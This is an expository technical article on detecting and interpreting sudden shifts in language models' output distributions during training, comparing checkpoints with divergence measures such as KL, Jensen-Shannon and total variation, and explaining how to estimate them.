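# Sudden shifts in a generative model's output distribution during training: how to measure and interpret them

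## Training checkpoints, output distributions and sudden shifts

A generative model is a program that assigns a probability to each output it could produce, such as a sentence or an image. Training changes those probabilities, usually by a small amount at a time. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can compare them to track how the outputs change. A sudden shift occurs when the probabilities change a lot within a short stretch of training, which happens occasionally. Such a shift may not be visible in the usual training statistics, and some sharp features in researchers' plots have other causes.

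### From a prompt to a probability

Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For Apertus, a Swiss family of models, the list has 131,072 entries, according to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*. Given a prompt, the network computes one number for every token on the list, its logit $z_i$, and converts the logits into probabilities:

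$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses when generating text. At $T=1$, the formula gives the probabilities that training optimizes. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and at very high $T$ all tokens become almost equally likely. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution.

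To produce a longer text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(x_k \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

Suppose the prompt is "The kettle is" and the model gives "on" a probability of 0.4, then "the" 0.5, then "stove" 0.3. The continuation "on the stove" has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. Anyone with access to the next-token probabilities can calculate this for any given text, but not for every possible text, since Apertus's vocabulary allows about $10^{51}$ continuations of ten tokens. In practice, "output distribution" means either the next-token distribution, which can be written out in full, or the distribution over whole texts, which researchers have to sample from. Both depend on the prompt,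 and a large shift on one prompt may disappear in an average over a thousand prompts.

### Training and its saved copies

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers. Each training step takes a batch of text, computes how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the average of $-\log P$ over all tokens in the batch, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In a trial for Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to a loss of 2.037. A model that gave the right token a probability of about 13% every time would have the same loss.

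The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. Large changes at the start tend to destabilise a run, so developers begin with a low rate and raise it during a warm-up stage. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate climbs for 2,000 steps, or about 8 billion tokens of text, and later declines to a tenth of its peak (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Shifts in the first few thousand steps therefore happen while the learning rate is changing, which is a reason to interpret them carefully.

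Chance also affects training. A run starts from random weights and goes through its text in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Most runs agreed closely. The two exceptions were both at the largest size, and both had loss spikes, which are brief jumps in training error. Restarting from the same weights does not guarantee the same results either. Developers reran the start of OLMo 2 1B's training from its original step 0 to save more checkpoints, and the new checkpoints differed from the old ones because training at this scale is not deterministic, according to the model card *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*.

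Many developers publish only the finished weights, so the study of shifts relies on the few who also publish intermediate checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* series for this purpose, training every model on the same data in the same order. Van der Wal and colleagues extended the series with runs that use new seeds. Intermediate checkpoints are also available for OLMo 3 and Apertus, which are much larger and more recent.

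| Series | Models | Length of each run | Saved copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each on two versions of the data | 143,000 steps, about 300 billion tokens | 154 per model: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| PolyPythias | 5 sizes, 14 to 410 million parameters, 9 new seeds each | As Pythia | Same schedule, about 7,000 in all |
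| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion parameters | 5.93 and 5.5 trillion tokens in the main stage | All intermediate checkpoints, labelled by stage and step |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion tokens | Intermediate checkpoints, on separate branches of the repository |

Pythia's 1,000-step checkpoint interval covers about 2.1 billion tokens throughout training. *OLMo* (2024) also reports checkpoints every 1,000 steps for the first OLMo, more than 500 in all. For OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B* gives a short command that lists every checkpoint by name, and the names contain step numbers, so a user can read the intervals off the list. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* likewise places the Apertus checkpoints under separate branch names. The Apertus developers doubled the batch size partway through training, after 8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and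 4.4 trillion for the larger. A thousand steps after the doubling therefore cover twice as much text as a thousand steps before it, and late change will look faster in a plot against steps than in a plot against tokens.

Apart from the extra seeds, all Pythia models were trained on the same batches in the same order, so a shift at the same step in every size might come from the text in those batches. Researchers can test this with the extra seeds, which were trained on different batches. OLMo 3 and Apertus have one main pretraining run per size, so researchers can't check a shift in those models against another run of the same size.

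### A smooth loss and a sudden answer

A toy model shows how the loss can be smooth even when output probabilities change abruptly. The model has 1,000 prompts, each with only two possible outputs, one right and one wrong. The right output starts with probability 0.1 on every prompt. That probability jumps to 0.9 at a different step for each prompt and stays there. The jumps are evenly spaced, one every 100 steps, over a run of 100,000 steps.

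On any single prompt the loss falls from $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ to $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ in one step. In the average over all the prompts, each jump is worth only 0.0022. After $t$ steps the average loss is very nearly

$$2.30 - 2.20 \cdot \frac{t}{100{,}000}$$

which on a plot is a straight line. It contains a thousand abrupt changes and shows none of them.

Some researchers think real training works roughly like this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a theory in which models acquire abilities in separate units, each perhaps abruptly. In this theory, the units matter for different fractions of the training text, and their combined effect on the loss is smooth. A sudden drop is visible only when many changes coincide. If fifty of the thousand toy prompts had jumped together, the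 average loss would have dropped by 0.11 in a single step, which is enough to notice. Most real transitions are too small for that, so a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that no sudden shift occurred.

There is a striking case in OLMo 3. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave saved copies of the 32-billion-parameter model a list of easy sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. After 2.17 trillion tokens of training the model got 81% of these right. At 2.19 trillion it got none, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Its loss and its scores on standard tests looked stable throughout. (Wen and colleagues average over four "seeds", but theirs reshuffle the example questions in the prompt and have nothing to do with the training run.)

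The toy model can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the right output's probability rises gradually from 0.49 to 0.51 over several thousand steps. At temperature zero, the software prints only the more likely output, so the printed answer changes from wrong to right at a single step. Accuracy on that prompt then jumps from 0 to 1, even though the distribution has barely changed. A sharp feature of this kind is a metric artefact, meaning that the measurement method produced it while the underlying change was gradual.

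A cusp and a sudden shift therefore need separate names. A cusp is a sharp corner or peak in a plotted curve. A sudden shift is a change in the output distribution that is large relative to the training interval in which it happens. Either can occur without the other. The first toy run has a thousand shifts but no cusp in its average loss. Apertus's training loss, on the other hand, jumps at several points where Hernández-Cano and colleagues changed the mixture of training text. The new text was harder or easier to predict on average, so the loss would have jumped even if the weights had not changed.

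A third possibility is that a single checkpoint behaves unusually, as happened in Pythia. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart on very short prompts such as "I" and "?", and found clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, one checkpoint gave very different outputs, and the next was almost back to normal. The peaks were real features of the checkpoints, but they did not mark a lasting change in behaviour.

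### What counts as a qualitative change

People who call a change "qualitative" often mean that the model starts doing something it did not do before. In the Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that models begin to give non-random answers to test questions at around step 1,000, across tasks and seeds. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models start to learn grammatical gender agreement, and at about the same time they shift abruptly towards male words in a test of gender bias.

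Others mean that a new mechanism has formed inside the network. The standard example is the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. In the sequence A B C A B, it finds the earlier A B and raises the probability of C. According to Barez and colleagues, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in the models where researchers first studied them, and the models' use of earlier context improved sharply over the same period. At Pythia's batch size, that window would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and contain exactly one saved copy. The OLMo 3 copies in the test with the sums were 20 billion tokens apart, eight times the length of the window.

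A model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms can change at different times. In grokking, known mainly from small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers who examined the internals of such networks found that the general method had been developing gradually between these two stages. A language model may also keep an ability while the components that carry it out are replaced by others. A test of behaviour will not detect this change.

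In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system of very many interacting parts. Physicists track it with a quantity called an order parameter, such as density for boiling water. The change is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size, so a true transition should look sharper as the system grows. Machine learning researchers usually use the term more loosely, for an abrupt change of some kind. Arnold and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both say they use it in this loose sense.

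A peak can appear without a phase transition in the strict sense, as one of Arnold and colleagues' results shows. They varied the temperature of a small Pythia model and found a peak near $T = 0.5$, above which the text turned random, much as a solid melts. They saw the same kind of peak in a crude model that samples words by their overall frequency, with no influence of one word on another. Without interactions there can be no collective change, so they concluded that "crossover" was the better word. Claims that a peak in a training curve marks a strict phase transition deserve at least as much suspicion.

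People disagree about how much of the abruptness comes from the models and how much from the scoring. One side argues that many "emergent" abilities result from all-or-nothing scoring, and expects gradual change beneath most sharp curves. The other points to sharp changes in continuous scores and in the loss on individual examples, where no threshold could have created the jump. Barez and colleagues lean towards the second view, though they grant that the choice of metric explains some cases and consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. The two toy runs suggest that both sides could be right about different prompts.

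Whether an ability develops gradually or abruptly matters for forecasting. If it grows gradually and only seems sudden because the scoring is coarse, a finer score on early checkpoints should let developers predict it. If it arrives abruptly, prediction is harder. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that predict a model's average loss from its size and its data, give little guidance about any single ability, and a safety test on an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the finished model. Changes inside a network might give earlier warning, but in nearly all the evidence so far, researchers identified the signal after training, when they already knew what they were looking for.

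Sudden shifts also matter for deciding when to test a model. A tester who had examined OLMo 3 only at 2.19 trillion tokens would have recorded that it could not do the sums, although it got four out of five right at the checkpoints just before and after. If the ability had been a dangerous one, the tester would have cleared the model.

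## Choosing a reference distribution and a divergence

Wen and colleagues found the dip in OLMo 3 because they happened to test sums that revealed it. Researchers can look for shifts without knowing which question to ask by comparing whole output distributions. They need a reference distribution to compare each checkpoint with, and a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Both choices affect where the curve of divergence over training bends. The reference usually matters more, because most divergences give similar results for small changes.

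### What a jump means under each reference

The training data is the most familiar reference, and the ordinary loss curve already uses it. If $d$ is the distribution of next tokens in the text and $p$ is the model's, the average loss is

$$-\sum_x d(x)\ln p(x) = -\sum_x d(x)\ln d(x) + \sum_x d(x)\ln\frac{d(x)}{p(x)}$$

The sum containing only $d$ is the entropy of the text, which has nothing to do with the model. The sum containing the ratio $d/p$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the data. On a fixed set of text, then, the loss is a KL curve raised by a constant, and a jump means that the model suddenly became better or worse at predicting that text. Changes among the model's wrong answers don't affect it. Suppose the text always continues a certain prompt with "on", and five successive checkpoints give these probabilities:

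| Checkpoint | "on" | "off" | "hot" | Loss | Moved since previous checkpoint | Moved since checkpoint 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.61 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The last two columns give the share of probability that has moved from one word to another. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the model's most probable wrong answer switches from "off" to "hot", a change that a person reading its output would notice at once. The loss falls smoothly through the switch, but the comparison with the previous checkpoint shows a spike and the comparison with checkpoint 1 shows a step.

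If the reference is the previous checkpoint, the curve measures how fast the output distribution is changing. A peak means that the outputs changed a lot between two checkpoints, but the change may not be an improvement and may not last. How large a change is unusual depends on the stage of training. Kishino, Takase and colleagues estimated typical values for Pythia, in bits per byte of text, in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025). Between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the median KL divergence was 0.067 in the first 50,000 steps and 0.011 in the last 50,000. A value of 0.07 is therefore typical early in the run, but late in the run it is about six times the median.

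They also found that storing a finished model's weights at 8-bit precision changes its outputs by a median of 0.44 bits per byte, forty times the late-training figure. They measured this on other models, but loading two checkpoints at different precisions should likewise produce a jump that has nothing to do with training.

Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed one, usually the first or the last, measures how far the output distribution is from that reference rather than how fast it is changing. A lasting shift appears as a step, and a temporary one as a spike. In fine-tuning, the usual fixed reference is the model before fine-tuning. In pretraining, the first checkpoint is a poor reference for late changes, because an untrained model gives all tokens nearly equal probability and every later checkpoint is far from that. The toy table has a milder version of this problem, since the distance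 from checkpoint 1 stays at 0.6 after checkpoint 3 although the model is still moving probability from "hot" to "on". The final checkpoint is a more sensitive reference for late changes, but it is available only after the run ends.

If the reference is a checkpoint from the middle of a run, the divergence curve has a cusp at that checkpoint. Kishino and colleagues followed Pythia from step 120,000 to step 130,000 and found that the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint grew roughly as the 0.2 power of the number of steps since that checkpoint. At that exponent, the divergence after 10,000 steps is only 1.6 times the divergence after 1,000. The curve rises steeply from zero and then almost levels off, wherever in late training the researcher places the reference. A researcher who didn't know this might report a sudden shift just after the reference checkpoint.

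Another run that differs only in its seed is harder to interpret as a reference, because it is changing too. A jump in the divergence curve means the two runs are separating or coming together, but the curve alone doesn't show which of them moved. The curve stays flat if both runs make the same change at the same step, but has a hump 2,000 steps wide if one makes it 2,000 steps after the other.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used this reference on five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, with 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The divergence between seeds barely changed until about step 16, fell sharply until step 256, rose sharply until about step 2,000, and then declined slowly in the larger models. The loss fell steadily over the same period, so between step 256 and about step 2,000 the runs were getting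 closer to the data while getting further from one another. Comparing each run only with the data would not show the sharp turn at step 256.

That turn calls for caution, partly because Fehlauer and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, everything up to step 2,000 would fit into the first 1.4% of the plot. They also warn that the fastest changes fell within the learning-rate warm-up.

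They explained the turn with a much simpler reference, a unigram model, which gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text and ignores the prompt. The Pythia models moved towards this distribution until about step 256, then away from it as they began to use context. Runs with different seeds converge early on because they all learn the same word frequencies, and then they start to use context in different ways. The step where the divergence from a unigram model is lowest is therefore a fairly good marker of when a model starts to use context. The unigram model is less useful later in training, because a competent model is always far from it and large changes in how the model uses context could leave the distance about the same.

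The last kind of reference is a parametric law, a formula with one or two adjustable numbers that the researcher fits to the model's own output. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, for instance, compared word counts with a Poisson distribution, the pattern of counts that independent random events produce. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, fitted a rank-frequency curve, in which the $r$-th most common token has frequency

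$$f(r) = \frac{C}{(r+q)^s}$$

Here $q$ flattens the curve for the most common tokens, $s$ sets how quickly it falls for rarer ones, and $C$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. With $q=0$ and $s=1$, the formula becomes Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. Across six finished models from different developers, 34 of 36 fits explained more than 94% of the variation in log-frequency.

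Because the researcher refits the law at each checkpoint, the reference moves with the model. A jump in the divergence means that the output departed from the law's general shape or returned to it, and the model can change a great deal without causing a jump. If word counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 3 at one checkpoint and mean 6 at the next, the divergence from the fitted Poisson is zero both times. A rank-frequency curve also doesn't show which token holds which rank, so two words could swap ranks without changing it. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, who use their score to detect errors, acknowledge a related limit, which is that it cannot detect faulty reasoning written in ordinary vocabulary.

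A fitted law's parameters are often more informative than how well it fits. The same six models all fit the law well, but their values of $q$ ranged from 1.63 to 3.69, with a statistical uncertainty of at most 0.10, so they were still easy to tell apart. When a fitted law is used on checkpoints, its parameters are worth plotting next to the divergence.

### From two distributions to one number

Most of the formulas in use belong to one family, the f-divergences. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes, and a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$,

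$$D_f(p,q) = \sum_x q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

Where the distributions agree, the ratio is 1 and the outcome adds nothing. Convexity guarantees that the total is never negative.

Arnold and colleagues chose this family partly because its members obey the data-processing inequality. If the outputs of both models go through the same procedure, such as sorting them into right and wrong, the divergence can shrink but not grow. A large divergence in a crude summary of sampled text therefore means that the full distributions differ at least as much. The guarantee does not cover text generated at temperature zero, because always picking the most likely token replaces the model's distribution instead of processing samples from it. A tiny change in probability can then change the answer.

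KL divergence is the member with $f(x) = x\ln x$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Take $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.1, 0.9)$, a model that has swapped its preference between two words. The sum is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9} = 0.8\ln 9$, or 1.76 nats. (A nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms; in bits the figure is 2.54.)

KL is asymmetric, although both directions give the same value for this pair because $p$ and $q$ are mirror images. Replacing $q$ with an even split $(0.5, 0.5)$ makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ 0.37 nats and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ 0.51 nats. The order of the arguments determines which kind of change counts most. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$ averages over what the new checkpoint writes, so it becomes large when the new checkpoint often produces something that the old one gave almost no probability. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$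 becomes large when something that used to be common has almost disappeared.

Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

In the example, $m$ is the even split. Each KL term is 0.37 nats, so their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is also 0.37 nats. The maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which occurs when the two distributions have no outcome in common. Differing conventions can make it hard to compare values across papers. Some authors leave out the factor of one half, which would give 0.74 here; some use base-2 logarithms, which would give 0.53; and some report the square root, 0.61.

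Total variation is simpler still:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

Total variation distance is the share of moved probability from the first table, and here it equals 0.80 out of a maximum of 1. If an output is equally likely to have come from $p$ or $q$, someone who sees only that output can guess its source with at most $(1+0.80)/2 = 90\%$ accuracy.

The divergences differ most when one distribution gives an outcome almost no probability. Keep $p$ at $(0.9, 0.1)$ and make the first entry of $q$ smaller and smaller:

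| $q$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| (0.001, 0.999) | 5.89 | 2.29 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| (0.000001, 0.999999) | 12.11 | 2.30 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Lowering a word's probability under $q$ from one in a thousand to one in a million can double $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, even though someone reading the output of $q$ would be unlikely to notice the change. Rounding aside, a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so KL between two checkpoints is finite. A reference distribution built from counts can contain zeros, in which case KL is infinite unless the researcher adds a little probability to every outcome, and the result then depends partly on how much is added.

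KL has no upper limit, so a few extreme cases can also dominate an average. Kishino and colleagues compared 66 pairs of models before and after fine-tuning and found a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte but a mean of 1.5.

Arnold and colleagues note that $D_{\mathrm{JS}} \le D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. A large Jensen-Shannon divergence or total variation therefore guarantees a sizeable KL, but KL can be large when both are small, as the last two rows of the table show. When KL peaks and the two bounded measures barely move, the likely cause is a few outcomes that were very improbable under the reference.

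### Why most divergences agree about small changes

Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability of output $x$ at training time $t$, and write the ratio $p_{t+\delta}(x)/p_t(x)$ as $1+u(x)$. If the change is small, so is $u$, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(1+u) \approx f(1) + f'(1)\,u + \tfrac12 f''(1)\,u^2$$

To get the divergence, multiply by $p_t(x)$ and add up over all outputs. The $f(1)$ term is zero by definition. The $f'(1)$ term also vanishes, because $\sum_x p_t(x)u(x)$ is the total change in probability, and probabilities add up to 1 both before and after. Only the squared term survives:

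$$D_f \approx \tfrac12 f''(1)\sum_x p_t(x)\,u(x)^2$$

The sum is the chi-squared divergence, another member of the family. *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives the precise version of this limit, which requires $f$ to have a continuous second derivative at 1.

If the probabilities also change smoothly with $t$, then $u(x) \approx \delta\,\partial \ln p_t(x)/\partial t$, and

$$D_f \approx \tfrac12 f''(1)\,F(t)\,\delta^2, \qquad F(t) = \sum_x p_t(x)\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_t(x)}{\partial t}\right)^2$$

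$F(t)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to training time. For KL, $f''(1)=1$, so the divergence is $\tfrac12 F\delta^2$, the form that appears in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012). For Jensen-Shannon, $f''(1)=\tfrac14$, so the divergence is $\tfrac18 F\delta^2$. Arnold and colleagues show that the linear score they prefer for language models also reduces to the Fisher information.

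So when successive checkpoints are close, KL in either direction is about four times the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and their curves have the same shape. The ratio is easy to compute, and a value far from four is a sign that some probabilities changed by large factors. It is 4.8 for the swap from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$, which is a large change, and reaches 23 in the table of near-zero probabilities.

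Total variation is the exception. Its function is $f(x)=\tfrac12|x-1|$, which has a corner at exactly the point where the expansion needs a second derivative. Putting $u$ in directly gives

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} \approx \frac{\delta}{2}\sum_x p_t(x)\left|\frac{\partial \ln p_t(x)}{\partial t}\right|$$

which is proportional to the step and not to its square. If a word's probability goes from 0.50 to 0.51, with one alternative, KL is 0.0002 nats and total variation is 0.01. Halve the change, and KL drops to a quarter while total variation drops to a half. Arnold and colleagues' main text gives the Fisher limit for any f-divergence, with total variation among their examples, but the proof in their appendix assumes a function that can be differentiated twice.

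Total variation can show a sharp corner in a plot even when the model changes steadily. If a model drifts at constant speed from $(0.1, 0.9)$ to $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the reference is an even split, the total variation at five evenly spaced checkpoints is 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which plots as a V. KL from the model to the even split is 0.37, 0.08, 0, 0.08 and 0.37, which plots as a rounded bowl. The model moves no differently at the halfway point, so the point of the V is an artefact of the metric.

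Uneven checkpoint spacing can produce another. Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 are 488 and then 1,000 steps apart. If a model drifted steadily, total variation from the previous checkpoint would double from one gap to the next, and KL would quadruple. Dividing KL by the square of the gap would overcorrect badly, because real training doesn't drift steadily. Under steady drift, KL from a fixed checkpoint would grow as the square of the number of steps, but Kishino and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.8 early in training, which later fell to 0.2. Much of the movement evidently cancels out over a thousand steps or more. Comparing only equal gaps is safer. The four-to-one ratio between KL and Jensen-Shannon holds even when drift is unsteady, since it requires only that the two distributions be close.

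### Which pairing suits which question

| Question | Reference | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| When did the outputs change most? | Previous checkpoint, at equal intervals | Jensen-Shannon |
| Did the change last? | A fixed checkpoint from before the change | Jensen-Shannon or total variation |
| Did the model get better at prediction? | Fixed held-out text | KL from data to model, which is the loss up to a constant |
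| Did it start producing something it almost never produced before? | An earlier checkpoint | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$ |
| Did it stop producing something common? | An earlier checkpoint | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$ |
| Do separate runs end up with the same distribution? | Another seed at the same step | KL averaged over both orders, or Jensen-Shannon |
| When did the prompt begin to matter? | Unigram model | KL or Jensen-Shannon |
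| Did the text take on a certain statistical shape? | Fitted law | KL, plotted with the fitted parameters |

For a first look without a particular hypothesis, a sensible default is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from both the previous checkpoint and a fixed one. It is symmetric, a single rare token can't make it arbitrarily large, and it is smooth where the two distributions are equal. KL is better when rare outputs matter most. Suppose a safety tester wants to know whether a model has begun, very occasionally, to write something dangerous. Total variation would be of little help, since it can't exceed 0.001 if the only change is a new output with a probability of one in a thousand. Even KL may be small. If that output previously had a probability of one in a billion, it contributes about 0.014 nats to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$. The tester would do better to track the probability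 of the dangerous output directly.

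## Estimating the divergence from probabilities or samples

Every formula so far assumes that the two distributions are known. In practice, a researcher has two sets of model weights and limited computing time. For language models, there are four common ways to estimate a divergence from these weights. They differ in how much computation they need and in what they measure, because some use text that people wrote and others use text that the model wrote.

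| Procedure | What it requires | Text | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact next-token sum | Full next-token probabilities from both checkpoints | Fixed | Choice of text, rounding |
| Sampling and scoring | The probability of a given text under both checkpoints | Written by the model | Chance |
| Log-likelihood vectors | The probability of a given text under each checkpoint | Fixed | An approximation that holds only for similar models |
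| Histogram | Generated text | Written by the model | An upward bias that grows with the number of categories |

### Adding up every possible next token

The most direct procedure is to run both checkpoints over the same fixed set of texts and compare their full next-token distributions at each position. Summing over the vocabulary gives the divergence at that position, and the result is the average over positions. Fehlauer and colleagues compared their Pythia seeds this way, computing one sum for each of their 4,662 tokens.

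Both checkpoints receive the same preceding tokens at every position, even where they would have continued differently. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when a compressed model and the original each generate text freely, one different token changes everything after it, so later differences no longer show how much the models disagree at any single position.

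The procedure needs only one pass over the text per checkpoint, but storage can be a problem. With Apertus's token list, 4,662 positions produce 611 million probabilities per checkpoint, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. To save space, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) kept only the original model's 64 most likely tokens at each position and merged the rest into one category. The full sum was larger by a median of 0.3% for KL and 0.1% for total variation. But Felicio compared finished models with altered copies of them. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly, so 64 tokens out of 50,000 would hold about 0.1% of it, and the shortcut would miss nearly any change.

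The remaining sampling error comes from the choice of text. Neighbouring positions are related, so it is safer to calculate the standard error from the variation between whole texts than from that between tokens. The two models also need the same token list, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out, which is rarely an obstacle within a single training run.

When two checkpoints are nearly identical, rounding errors can distort the computed KL. The true value is very small, but the software computes it by adding larger positive and negative terms, whose rounding errors don't shrink with the total. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested PyTorch on 8.5 million inputs. For simple distributions in 32-bit arithmetic, over 85% of results were off by at least 1% when the true KL was near $10^{-7}$. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same happened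 near $10^{-3}$. Some results were negative, which is impossible for a true KL. The usual advice is to replace negative results with zero, but this doesn't correct the many wrong results that are positive.

A safer formula is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x \left[p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - p(x) + q(x)\right]$$

The two extra terms cancel in the total because $p$ and $q$ each sum to 1, and they ensure that no single term is negative. Yang and colleagues' correction for token distributions is equivalent, with a series expansion for the smallest terms. It also starts from the logits, because no later formula can remove the error in probabilities that the software has already rounded.

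Between consecutive Pythia checkpoints late in training, the KL divergence is about 0.03 nats per token, assuming a token averages four bytes. 32-bit arithmetic is precise enough for a value of this size, but 16-bit arithmetic is riskier because at many positions the next token is nearly certain and the divergence is far below the average.

### Scoring text that the model wrote

A fixed corpus may not show how a model behaves on its own output. The alternative is to generate texts from one checkpoint and work out how probable each of them is under both. If $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are texts from $p$, the estimate is

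$$\hat D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{p(x_m)}{q(x_m)}$$

This is correct on average, because KL is the average of that log-ratio over the outputs of $p$, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off. Suppose $p = (0.50, 0.50)$ and $q = (0.51, 0.49)$. Each sample contributes either −0.0198 or +0.0202, which is about a hundred times larger in magnitude than the true KL of 0.0002. Even with 10,000 samples, the standard error is as large as the KL itself, and the estimate will often be negative.

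The same arithmetic gives a rule for planning. When the next-token distributions are close, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL, so the standard error as a fraction of the KL is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}}}$$

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) provide a check on the rule in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews, and estimated the KL divergence of the resulting model from the model before this fine-tuning. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the estimates averaged 6.76 nats and had a standard deviation of 0.16, the same standard deviation the rule gives.

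They reduced the standard deviation to 0.11 by replacing part of the randomness with exact sums. The log-ratio of a text is a sum over its tokens. At each position, the plain estimate uses the log-ratio of the token that happened to come up, and theirs uses the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. In effect, this is the exact procedure again, with the model's own writing as the fixed text. The result is still correct on average and is never negative. It adds little work, because the network has to compute the full next-token distribution anyway, and the gain in precision is worth about twice as many samples. (Another correction, common in reinforcement learning, did much worse, averaging 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.)

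Jensen-Shannon divergence has a similar estimator, which Arnold and colleagues describe. The researcher generates equally many texts from both checkpoints. For each text, the probability that it came from the checkpoint that actually produced it is

$$P(\text{own}\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{own}}(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The average of $\ln\left(2P(\text{own}\mid x)\right)$ over all the texts estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence. One text can contribute at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whereas in the KL estimate, a text that is a billion times less probable under $q$ than under $p$ contributes 20.7.

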